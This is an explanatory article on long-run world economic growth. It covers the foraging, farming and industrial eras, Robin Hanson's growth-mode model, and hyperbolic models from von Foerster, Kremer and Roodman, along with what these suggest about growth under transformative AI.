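# Past changes in economic growth and human values, and what they can tell us about transformative AI

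## How have growth and ways of life changed over human history?

For most of their history, people lived by hunting and gathering. Some began to farm around 12,000 years ago, and a little over 250 years ago Britain began to industrialise, followed by much of the world. Economists and historians often treat foraging, farming and industry as separate eras, because the world economy grew far faster in each than in the one before. Family life, politics and moral attitudes changed too. Some writers infer from this record that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could start a fourth era, with even faster growth and another change in values.

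### Foragers, farmers and industry

Foragers lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, mostly in small bands that moved when food ran out. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), about 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, less than half the present population of London. Before that, the population was often well under one million for long periods.

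Farming produced far more food from a given piece of land than foraging did, and it tied people to that land. Villages came first, then towns, taxes, states and standing armies, though most people still worked the fields. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, by the economist Bradford De Long (1998), puts the world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, only 5 million in 5000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 720 million in 1750. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by Robin Hanson (1998), fits a model to De Long's output series. In that model, farming overtook hunting as the larger part of the world economy only around 5000 BCE. The usual date for the shift to farming, 10,000 BCE, therefore marks the first farmers, and much of the world went on foraging for thousands of years afterwards.

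Industrial societies depend on machines, fossil fuels and organised research. Most of their people live in towns, spend years at school and work for wages away from home. World population passed 1 billion soon after 1800 and was an estimated 8.2 billion in 2024 (United Nations, 2024).

### Measuring growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. It is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). Statisticians count only the value each producer adds. For example, a bakery contributes the price of its bread minus the price of its flour, which avoids counting the flour twice.

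Estimates of world output depend heavily on the prices used. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), valued world output in 2025 at $118 trillion at market exchange rates and $210 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries. Long-run series use purchasing power parity and hold prices fixed at those of a single year, often 1990. World output in 2019 was $141 trillion in the IMF's series but $74 trillion in 1990 prices. Growth rates are therefore more comparable across sources than levels are.

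A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. That percentage can be very small, although in everyday speech "exponential" means fast. The time the quantity takes to double is called its doubling time, and for small rates it is about 70 divided by the yearly percentage. At 3% a year, the doubling time is about 23 years. The same rule can be used to estimate the growth rate from the doubling time, so a quantity that doubles every 900 years grows by about 70 divided by 900, or slightly under 0.08%, a year.

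De Long's estimates imply that world output doubled about every 900 years between the year 1 and 1500. At that rate, an economy grows by about 5.5% over a lifetime of 70 years, and few people would notice, since a single bad harvest could move output by more. The IMF measured world growth of 3.4% in 2025, and in October 2026 it forecast 3.1% for 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). An economy growing at 3% becomes about eight times as large over 70 years.

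The table compares the eras. Its income and output figures come from the version of De Long's series that excludes his later, admittedly arbitrary adjustment for new kinds of goods.

| | Foraging | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate dates | before 10,000 BCE | 10,000 BCE to 1750 | since 1750 |
| World population | up to 4 million | 4 million to 720 million | 720 million to 8.2 billion |
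| Yearly income per person, 1990 prices | about $340 | $330 to $660 | $660 in 1750, $6,100 in 2000 |
| Doubling time of world output | about 200,000 years | about 900 years (from 1 to 1500) | about 18 years (from 1950 to 2000) |
| Quality of the figures | guesses | mostly guesses, firmer after 1700 | estimates at first, now largely measured |

The recent numbers come from censuses and national accounts. Our World in Data's *Population* (2026) uses the historical database HYDE for years before 1800, United Nations figures from 1950 onward, and a third source in between. Toby Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six population datasets and found that all of them relied on educated guesswork for the distant past. Reliable census data begin only around 1900. HYDE's compilers put its margin of error at 10% for 1800, 25% for 1700,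 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BCE. With a 95% margin, the 4 million foragers could have been as few as 200,000 or as many as nearly 8 million.

Estimates of income are even less certain. De Long had the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world income per person back to 1820. For earlier dates he had to work out incomes from population, which he thought he could do because of how farming societies grew.

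### When more output meant more people

Farmers kept finding better seeds, tools and breeds, yet in 1750 they were hardly richer than foragers had been. The English economist Thomas Malthus gave the classic explanation in 1798. If a better plough raises a village's harvest by a tenth, everyone eats better for a while, couples marry earlier and more of their children survive. The population grows but the amount of land does not, so each extra worker adds less grain than the last. Income per person falls back until births and deaths balance again. The village then has more people, each about as poor as their grandparents were. Economists call conditions Malthusian when extra output leads to more people rather than lasting gains in income per person.

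By De Long's figures, world output rose about 345-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1750. Population rose 180-fold over that period, while income per person did not quite double. Between 1800 and 2000, by contrast, output rose 59-fold, with population growing sevenfold and income per person more than eightfold.

If nearly everyone lives close to subsistence, output is roughly the number of people multiplied by the cost of keeping one of them alive, so population can stand in for output before about 1800. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) starts its history of gross world product (GWP) this way, multiplying 4 million people by $400 a year to get $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. De Long instead estimated incomes from the rate of population growth. He noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when incomes were higher.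 Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He applied that relationship to earlier periods, inferring low medieval incomes from slow population growth in the Middle Ages.

Both methods assume Malthusian conditions, so the flat early incomes they produce don't independently show that incomes were flat. With that caveat, Newberry reads the record as showing that population growth sped up twice, around the start of farming and again around the industrial revolution, while income per person began to rise only with industry.

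At first, industrial growth followed the old pattern on a larger scale. Incomes rose, death rates fell, and population grew faster than ever, doubling from 2.5 billion to 5 billion between 1950 and 1987. But as people grew richer, they began to have fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. The population growth rate peaked at 2.2% a year in the early 1960s and has since halved. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, put the average number of children per woman at about five in 1950 and a little above two today.

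Even that may be out of date. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick find that the global birth rate has now fallen below replacement, the rate that keeps a population steady. They expect population to peak in 2056, whereas the United Nations expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

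After the demographic transition, higher output no longer led to more people, so population stopped being a good guide to the size of the economy. This interrupted a feedback loop that several theories of growth rely on, in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output supports more people. Much of the argument about AI and growth is about whether machines could restore that loop.

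### Substitutes and complements

Much of that argument depends on the economic distinction between substitutes and complements. Two inputs to production are substitutes when more of one can do the work of the other, as a gas boiler can replace a wood stove. They are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a second lorry is of little use to a firm until it has a second driver.

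Most pairs of inputs lie in between, and economists measure where a pair lies with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which producers shift their mix of the two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. They call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one.

Hanson applies the same idea to whole ways of life. Hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, so farming largely replaced hunting, and in his model this transition is sharp. Farming and industry supported each other. Better farming freed workers for the factories, farms adopted technology from industry, and in his model the transition from farming to industry is much more gradual.

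For AI, the important inputs are labour (workers) and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, treats the two as complements today, or at most on the borderline between complements and substitutes. When inputs are complements, the scarcer one limits output. A country can build more machines by saving more, but saving doesn't give it more workers, so lasting growth has needed technology that makes each worker more productive. In developed countries, productivity per worker has grown by about 2% a year since the industrial revolution. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, including building machines, the shortage of workers would no longer limit growth.

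### Transformative AI, emulations and values

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition doesn't specify how the AI works. Trammell and Korinek use the term more narrowly, for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. An AI that radically changed politics and family life while economic growth stayed at 3% would meet only the broader definition.

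An emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Ems are hypothetical, but they are prominent in this literature because Hanson worked out in detail what an economy of ems might be like. Unlike an AI system trained on data, an em would start with the memories, habits and loyalties of the person whose brain was modeled. Because an em would be software, its owner could copy it, and the number of workers could grow as fast as the supply of computers to run them.

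"Values" is an especially ambiguous word because it covers three things that can differ: what people say is right, what they do, and what their institutions reward. A society could preach large families, have small ones, and promote employees who have no children. A survey measures the first of these, a parish register of births the second, and a record of pay and promotions the third. Evidence that a new economy changed what institutions reward therefore does not establish that it changed people's sense of right and wrong. What people say is right may change generations later, or may never change.

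The world economy began growing much faster after farming and again after industry. Holden Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that this raises the question of whether a still faster phase could follow. Hanson extrapolates from past eras and gets a next doubling time measured in weeks. Trammell and Korinek argue more modestly that, over a long enough span, the steady growth of the industrial period looks like an anomaly, and that there are no good grounds for ruling out another acceleration.

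The other inference is about values. Foragers, farmers and industrial peoples seem to have differed in their typical attitudes to rank, work and family. If those attitudes grew out of how people made their living, a new way of making a living should bring new attitudes, perhaps including some that most people now would find repugnant. Unlike the inference about growth, this one assumes that the economy shaped people's values and did not merely change alongside them. A sound forecast of growth would not establish that assumption, because either could change greatly without the other. For example, world output could double every year in a society with the morals of 2026.

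## What is a growth mode, and what did Robin Hanson's model predict?

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate, set by one main way of producing and innovating. Robin Hanson built a formal model of foraging, farming and industry as successive growth modes, fitted it to estimates covering two million years, and used it to project a fourth. Holden Karnofsky of Cold Takes calls Hanson's model the main attempt he knows of to explore whether an even faster mode could follow industry.

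Hanson observes that, at any time, some activities are growing much faster than the economy around them. Nearly all of them slow down once the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, one reorganises the economy so thoroughly that it keeps growing at the same rate, and total growth rises to match. On this view, the new economy exists inside the old one for a long time before anyone could detect it in total output.

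Hanson wrote the paper in 1998 and revised it twice in 2000. The tables, errors and projections described below come from the May 2000 version.

### The data

Hanson's series has 54 points, running from 2 million BCE to 2000. Most are De Long's estimates of world output. For the period before 10,000 BCE, De Long relied on speculations published in 1960. Hanson replaced these with two population figures from more recent work on human genetics and prehistory, about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. He measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

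Hanson also used De Long's preferred series, which adjusts for new kinds of goods. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the rise in output per person since then by a further four. This makes recent growth look considerably faster than it does in conventional statistics, which matters when comparing the model with what happened later.

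### Adding exponentials together

Hanson's simpler model treats world output as a sum of terms, each with its own starting size and its own fixed doubling time:

W(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

Here W is world output, t is time in years, each A is the size of a term at year zero, and each T is that term's doubling time. The total's growth rate is the average of the terms' growth rates, weighted by their sizes. A small, fast-growing term therefore adds little at first, and the total's growth rate approaches that term's rate only as the term catches up with the largest one.

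For example, the farming term doubles every 860 years and overtakes the hunting term in 4700 BCE. On that basis, farming would have made up 1% of the world economy around 10,400 BCE, close to the usual date for the first farmers. Total growth would have sped up gradually over the next 5,700 years. Around 7500 BCE, farming would have been roughly a tenth of the economy, and total output would have been growing about 25 times faster than under hunting alone, but only about a tenth as fast as farming itself.

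Four terms fit the data well, with an average error of 1.8%, and three fit visibly worse. Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises with the size of the economy. It had fewer adjustable numbers, an average error of 10%, and reached infinite output in 2004. These percentages are probably errors in the logarithm of output, since that is what Hanson fitted. If so, the four-term curve typically missed output itself by tens of per cent.

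One of the four terms, which doubles every 58 years and is the largest from 1730 to 1903, doesn't correspond to any recognisable way of life. Hanson thought it appeared only because a plain sum cannot produce a transition as slow as the one from farming to industry.

### A formula for sharp and gradual transitions

To remove that term, Hanson replaced the plus sign with a formula that economists use for combining inputs, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form. It joins an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

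C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The exponent a sets how sudden the transition is. At a = 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. As a grows large, the formula approaches the larger of x and y, so the economy switches almost instantly from one growth rate to the other. As a falls towards zero, the transition becomes slower. Hanson joined hunting to farming with one exponent, then joined the result to industry with another.

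| | Doubling time, sum of four | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from | CES exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |
| Average error | 1.8% | | 1.7% | | |

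Both models have eight adjustable numbers, and the CES version's total squared error is 8.5% smaller. Hanson preferred the CES version, though such a small difference in fit is only a weak reason to choose it.

In the CES form, the growth rate of the total is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, so the exponent a determines how gradually the weight shifts as the new mode grows. With an exponent of 2.4, farming has 16% of the weight when it is half the size of hunting and 84% when it is twice the size. With an exponent of 0.094, industry already has about a third of the weight when it is a thousandth the size of the older economy. The weight on farming rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three farming doublings. The same change for industry takes about 430 years, roughly from 1805 to 2235, or 68 industrial doublings.

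Hanson reads an exponent above one as a sign that the new mode replaced the old, and an exponent below one as a sign that the two helped each other. The standard definition separates substitutes from complements differently, using the elasticity of substitution. In this formula that is 1/(1 − a), or about 1.1 for industry, so farming and industry would be weak substitutes. His claim that industry arrived much more gradually than farming, relative to its own speed, doesn't depend on whether the two are called substitutes or complements.

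The CES fit also implies an industrial mode that doubles every 6.3 years, or grows by almost 12% a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown. Hanson's explanation is that the transition was only half finished in 2000, so much of the non-farming economy still belonged to the "old" mode. His popular version, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, likewise describes the world as slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years.

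### Projecting the next mode

To say anything about a fourth mode, Hanson had to assume that it would resemble the earlier ones. He assumed that the factor by which growth speeds up comes from the same distribution each time, and that the amount of growth a mode produces before the next one takes over also follows a fixed distribution of its own.

To get three past speed-ups instead of two, he added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years. The CES doubling times imply that hunting grew about 150 times faster than brains had, farming about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 145 times faster than farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

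At a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, an economy doubles almost 23 times in a year and grows to between six and seven million times its original size. At 1.3 weeks, it doubles 40 times and grows about a trillionfold. By comparison, Hanson's data show about 26 doublings over the previous two million years.

The estimate's precision, which Hanson called remarkable, comes from his choice of formula. The four-term sum, which fits almost as well, gives estimates of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years for the next mode's doubling time. The longer two come from treating the unnamed 58-year term as a real mode, which makes the last two speed-ups much smaller. A four-year doubling time would mean growth of 19% a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but is a very different forecast from a trillionfold increase.

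Brain size is also a weak example of a growth mode because, as Hanson admits, brain growth is not obviously growth in output. He included it because an economy of human-like creatures could not exist until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain.

To estimate when the next transition would come, Hanson asked when industry would have produced as many doublings of output as earlier modes had. In the CES model, industry would match hunting in 1976 and farming in 1996, both already past when he wrote, and the brain mode in 2072. Counting the doublings of each term separately, instead of those of total output, gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. The sum of four exponentials gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. From this spread he concluded that a transition was likely within a century.

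A new growth mode might arrive with very little warning. Hanson sketched a transition to a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, which became noticeable in 2041, a date he picked for illustration. In 2040 the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value, which no statistical office could detect. In 2041 the increase is 6%, equivalent to growth of 3.18% instead of 3%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had between 2 million BCE and 2040.

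Hanson's published forecasts have varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the May 2000 paper, he concludes that a dramatic change within a century is hard to escape if one takes the model seriously. In a different abstract, apparently from the October 2000 revision, he writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode, with a doubling time in days. Hanson's confidence changed more between these two versions than his predicted doubling time did, since 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days.

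In a 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Econlib (2008), Hanson gave a range of a week to a month for the economy's future doubling time. He based this on a speed-up of 60 to 250 times. Applied to the 15-year doubling time he mentions in the same passage, that speed-up would give three weeks to three months. His range roughly follows only from a six-year doubling time, which the economy hasn't reached.

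### Predictions against later growth

Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and projecting the next hundred years. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow by a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. The CES model predicted a factor of 22, mainly because it put the crossover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years. He concluded that the model's growth rates were more reliable than its dates.

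The four-term sum's result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Britain, Germany and the United States had already industrialised by 1900, so the model had to extend a growth mode that was already under way, which is much easier than predicting a new one. Hanson also chose four terms after seeing the data up to 2000.

The actual factor of 37 also depends on De Long's adjustment for new goods. The adjustment, spread evenly over the two centuries after 1800, doubles the growth factor for the twentieth century, so a conventional figure would be around 18. The two predictions would also be lower without the adjustment, because it raised the nineteenth-century growth they were based on.

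Growth since 2000 is a cleaner test because Hanson could not have fitted his model to it. The model's figures in this table are calculated from his rounded parameters.

| | Growth in output, 2000 to 2019 | Yearly growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of four exponentials | 2.4-fold | 4.7% |
| CES model | 2.7-fold | 5.8% |
| Actual | 2.0-fold | 3.4% |

The actual figures are Roodman's for 2000 to 2019 and the IMF's for 2025. They don't adjust for new goods, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Hanson. If De Long's adjustment had continued at the same pace, it would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year. Actual growth would then be 2.3-fold between 2000 and 2019 and about 4.1% in 2025. That almost closes the gap for the sum of four, but the CES model's predictions are still well above the adjusted figures.

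The CES model also implies that growth should have risen from about 5.1% a year in 2000 to 5.8% in 2025, and should eventually reach almost 12%. World growth has not risen this way. The fit to data up to 1900 suggested a later transition, but moving the crossover to 2060 and leaving everything else unchanged still implies growth of 4.7% in 2025. This doesn't refute the model, since 25 years is short compared with a transition lasting more than four hundred years, but it weakens the case for the 6.3-year doubling time from which Hanson projects the next mode.

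Hanson proposed his own tests of the model in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*. He says the model implies that within a century or so, the economy will shift over five years to doubling every month or faster. Such a change would be unusually easy to recognise, but we might not be able to reject the forecast until the next century.

Some archaeologists have argued that human behaviour changed abruptly about 50,000 years ago, which would be an extra revolution that doesn't fit the model. In the same post, Hanson cites newer finds against them, including stone-tipped spears made 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden jump, but we would also expect a gradual build-up if growth had accelerated continuously. Hanson also now describes the arrival of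 farming as about as smooth as that of industry, whereas farming's arrival was much sharper in the CES fit.

### What could start a new mode?

Hanson's main suggestion for why faster growth did not start earlier is that some ways of growing may be impossible until the world economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. A city of specialised trades, for example, needs enough farmers nearby to feed it. In another version, a larger economy produces more attempts to find a new mode, so one eventually succeeds. Either way, transitions would tend to come when the economy reaches a particular size, rather than after a set number of years.

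He also looked for what distinguishes industry from farming by searching for activities that grew at the industrial rate before the whole economy did. Science was the best candidate. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10.

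Hanson tentatively suggests that farming societies spread knowledge slowly from place to place, along with seeds and tools, while industrial societies spread it through networks of specialists who write to one another. The evidence is weak, as he says, because a researcher who can choose among measures that double every 10, 15 and 20 years can match almost any industrial growth rate. He thought machines that could do most human work were the most likely cause of the next mode, and wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that human-level machine intelligence "would do nicely".

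### Roodman's objections

David Roodman, who built a rival model, has made the most technical criticisms of Hanson's. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he points out that Hanson never says how the errors in his model are supposed to behave. Without that, one could claim that world output follows any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, and attribute every discrepancy to error.

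Statisticians avoid this by assuming, for instance, that each error is independent of the one before. They can then check the assumption. If a curve runs below the data for several points in a row, it probably has the wrong shape. Hanson reports that his largest errors come from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which suggests they are not independent. He also gives no margins of error for his doubling times. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is therefore narrow only because three ratios happened to be similar, and it doesn't measure how uncertain the forecast is.

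Roodman also objects that nothing in the model generates the modes. A theory of growth normally includes a differential equation, a rule that gives the economy's rate of change at each moment from its current state. Roodman (2020) argues in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that a sum of exponentials can be derived from such an equation, but that this would mean the seeds of farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago.

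This cannot be literally true. A term that doubles every 15 years was a billion times smaller 450 years earlier, so the industrial economy of 1903 would have been just large enough to feed one or two people in the 1450s, and less than one person before that. The problem would go away if industry could start from nothing once the economy reached a minimum size. Hanson offers that idea as an interpretation, but the equations he fitted include no such threshold. The model describes past accelerations without explaining why they came when they did, so it gives no independent reason to expect another.

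The last objection, from Roodman, is that Hanson's reasoning also leads to infinity in finite time if one keeps applying it. This would remove part of the appeal of exponential modes, which is that, unlike a hyperbola, they never reach infinity. Suppose each mode is 150 times faster than the last and lasts for nine doublings. A mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks would be over in 21 weeks. The next would double every two and a half hours and last about a day, and the one after that would double every minute and last less than ten minutes. An endless series of modes would therefore fit into about 21 weeks and a day.

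Hanson had already rejected an infinite series of growth modes as unreasonable. He expected growth to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next transition, since even an economy that doubled only every two years would double twenty times in forty years. Roodman accepts that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and thinks the last one may already be over.

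## Did growth accelerate continuously instead?

In Hanson's account, growth speeds up only when a new mode takes over from an old one. The main rival account is that a single process runs through all of history, and the growth rate rises with the size of the economy or the population. It treats farming and industry as irregularities in a continuous acceleration.

### The hyperbolic equation

The model has one rule, which sets the growth rate g of an economy of size y:

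g = s · y^B

The constant s sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the economy's size. If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy's size doubles its growth rate. If B is 0.5, the economy has to become four times as large before its growth rate doubles.

The growth rate is the change in y per year divided by y, so the same rule can be written as a differential equation:

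dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The easiest way to solve it is to follow y^(−B) instead of y. By the chain rule, y^(−B) changes at a rate of −B · y^(−B−1) · dy/dt, which simplifies to −sB. This is a constant, so y^(−B) falls in a straight line from its starting value:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sB · t

Because y^(−B) falls in a straight line over time, it eventually reaches zero, at which point y is infinite. This happens at t = y₀^(−B) / (sB), which is a finite date for any B above zero.

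Starting the clock today, with y as the current size, gives the time left:

T = y^(−B) / (sB) = 1 / (B · s · y^B) = 1 / (B · g)

The time left is therefore 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. For example, if B is 1 and the economy is growing at 2% a year, 50 years remain. The first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth because the curve for B = 1 is a hyperbola.

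Neither output nor population can be infinite, so the equation must fail before that date. Researchers disagree about how well it describes the past and whether it has already failed.

### The doomsday forecast of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied the equation to world population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three authors, from an electrical engineering department in Illinois, reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They fitted 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got:

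N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent 0.99 is 1/B, so B is about 1.01. The typical error was about 7%, and the date of infinite population was uncertain by 5.5 years either way. They still gave an exact date for doomsday, Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

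The authors did not expect an infinite population either. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold population steady by keeping the average family to just over two children, and mentioned taxes on larger families as one possible method. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that readers who treat the date as a serious forecast miss this.

The date has now passed. For 2023, the formula gives a population of about 50 billion, but the actual figure was about 8 billion. Still, the formula worked well for three decades after publication. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion, close to the US Census Bureau's estimate of 5.3 billion.

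Sources give different but compatible dates for when population diverged from the formula. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the divergence in the 1960s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy only began to falter around 1993. In 1960 population was somewhat larger than the formula predicted, and was growing at about 2% a year rather than the predicted 1.5%. The growth rate then fell, while the formula implied that it would rise to 3.7% by 2000 and 14% by 2020. Because population started out above the formula's prediction, it stayed above until the 1990s.

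Population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children, which, as Cohen says, von Foerster did not allow for. Famine and overcrowding had little to do with it. The average family is now close to the size that von Foerster's proposed "peoplo-stat" was meant to enforce through taxes, though this happened mostly without them.

A single hyperbola probably never described the whole of history, either. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 fits well only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve, which would have reached only about 0.8 billion people today. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) likewise finds that the 1960 equation works best for the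 first 290 years of the industrial era.

A break around 1700 is closer to Hanson's model than to von Foerster's. However, Yakovenko's slower curve also accelerates from about 3000 BCE, whereas Hanson's farming mode grows at a constant rate. The population record therefore fits neither model in its simplest form.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic theory of why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. A plough can work only one field at a time, but everyone can copy its design, and inventing it takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone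 can benefit from all of them.

Kremer combines this with Malthusian conditions, so more people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people.

In the model, output is A · p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A · p^(α−1). If population always adjusts until income is back at subsistence, a 1% improvement in technology supports 1/(1 − α)% more people. Landowners receive a share 1 − α of output. Kremer's generous estimate of this share is a third, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

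Technology grows at a rate of r · p, where r is each person's productivity as an inventor. Putting the two steps together gives:

growth rate of population = r · p / (1 − α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1, which is almost exactly what von Foerster had found by fitting a curve.

Kremer tested it on population estimates going back a million years. He found that yearly population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, larger populations would not have grown any faster. When he estimated B from the data, he got 1.03 using figures up to 1980 and 1.22 using figures up to 1960. Most of the early figures are guesses, though, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that they are too unreliable to support Kremer's conclusion.

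### Regions cut off from one another

Kremer's other test depends less on ancient population figures. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. People in the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania then had almost no contact with one another until after 1492. If they all began with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

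By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order in technology as in land area. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even some mainland tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, which is much smaller than Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order.

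He also used the model to predict each region's population density, after setting the inventors' productivity so that the prediction was correct for the Old World.

| | Land area, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

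The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are close, but the one for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. To match the Old World, Kremer also needed population growth to depend on population size about six times as strongly as his worldwide estimates suggest. The ranking is better evidence than these predictions, but it covers only four cases. Larger regions also have more kinds of climate, plants and animals, which could have helped their inhabitants even if the number of inventors made no difference.

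Islands provide more cases. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* finds that, around the time of early European contact, islands with small populations had simpler tools. Two earlier studies of continental peoples had found no such link, but they had no data on contact between neighbouring groups, so they couldn't distinguish isolated small groups from those that could borrow ideas from larger ones. There is therefore fairly good evidence for Kremer's mechanism in small, isolated populations, but weaker evidence that it explains why growth sped up worldwide.

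### Adding chance to the model

Roodman applied the hyperbolic equation to world output instead of population. He wrote his paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in 2026, using data through 2019. He added to the equation both depreciation, a constant rate at which productive capacity is lost, and random shocks. The shocks have lasting effects because later growth depends on the economy's size. A plague that shrinks the economy, for example, also delays the growth that would have followed.

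Roodman fitted the model by calculating how probable each estimate of world output was, given the one before it. Using data going back to 10,000 BCE, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A B of zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth, is many standard errors away. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* reports that world output from the year 1 to 1973 followed a curve proportional to 1 over the square of the time left until the curve reaches infinity, which corresponds to a B of 0.5.

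In Roodman's simulations of alternative histories, chance greatly affects when growth takes off. One history takes off before 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE. But when the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite is only about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

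That date changes little if the ancient figures are wrong in a consistent direction. When Roodman raised or lowered the oldest estimates almost threefold, with smaller changes to later ones, the median moved only to 2043 or 2050. Recent data matter much more. When the same series stopped in 2000, the median was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data made it 16 years later.

The model also fits the industrial revolution poorly. Roodman refitted it using only data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so only about one in twenty produced an economy that large. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the intervening data. The four figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

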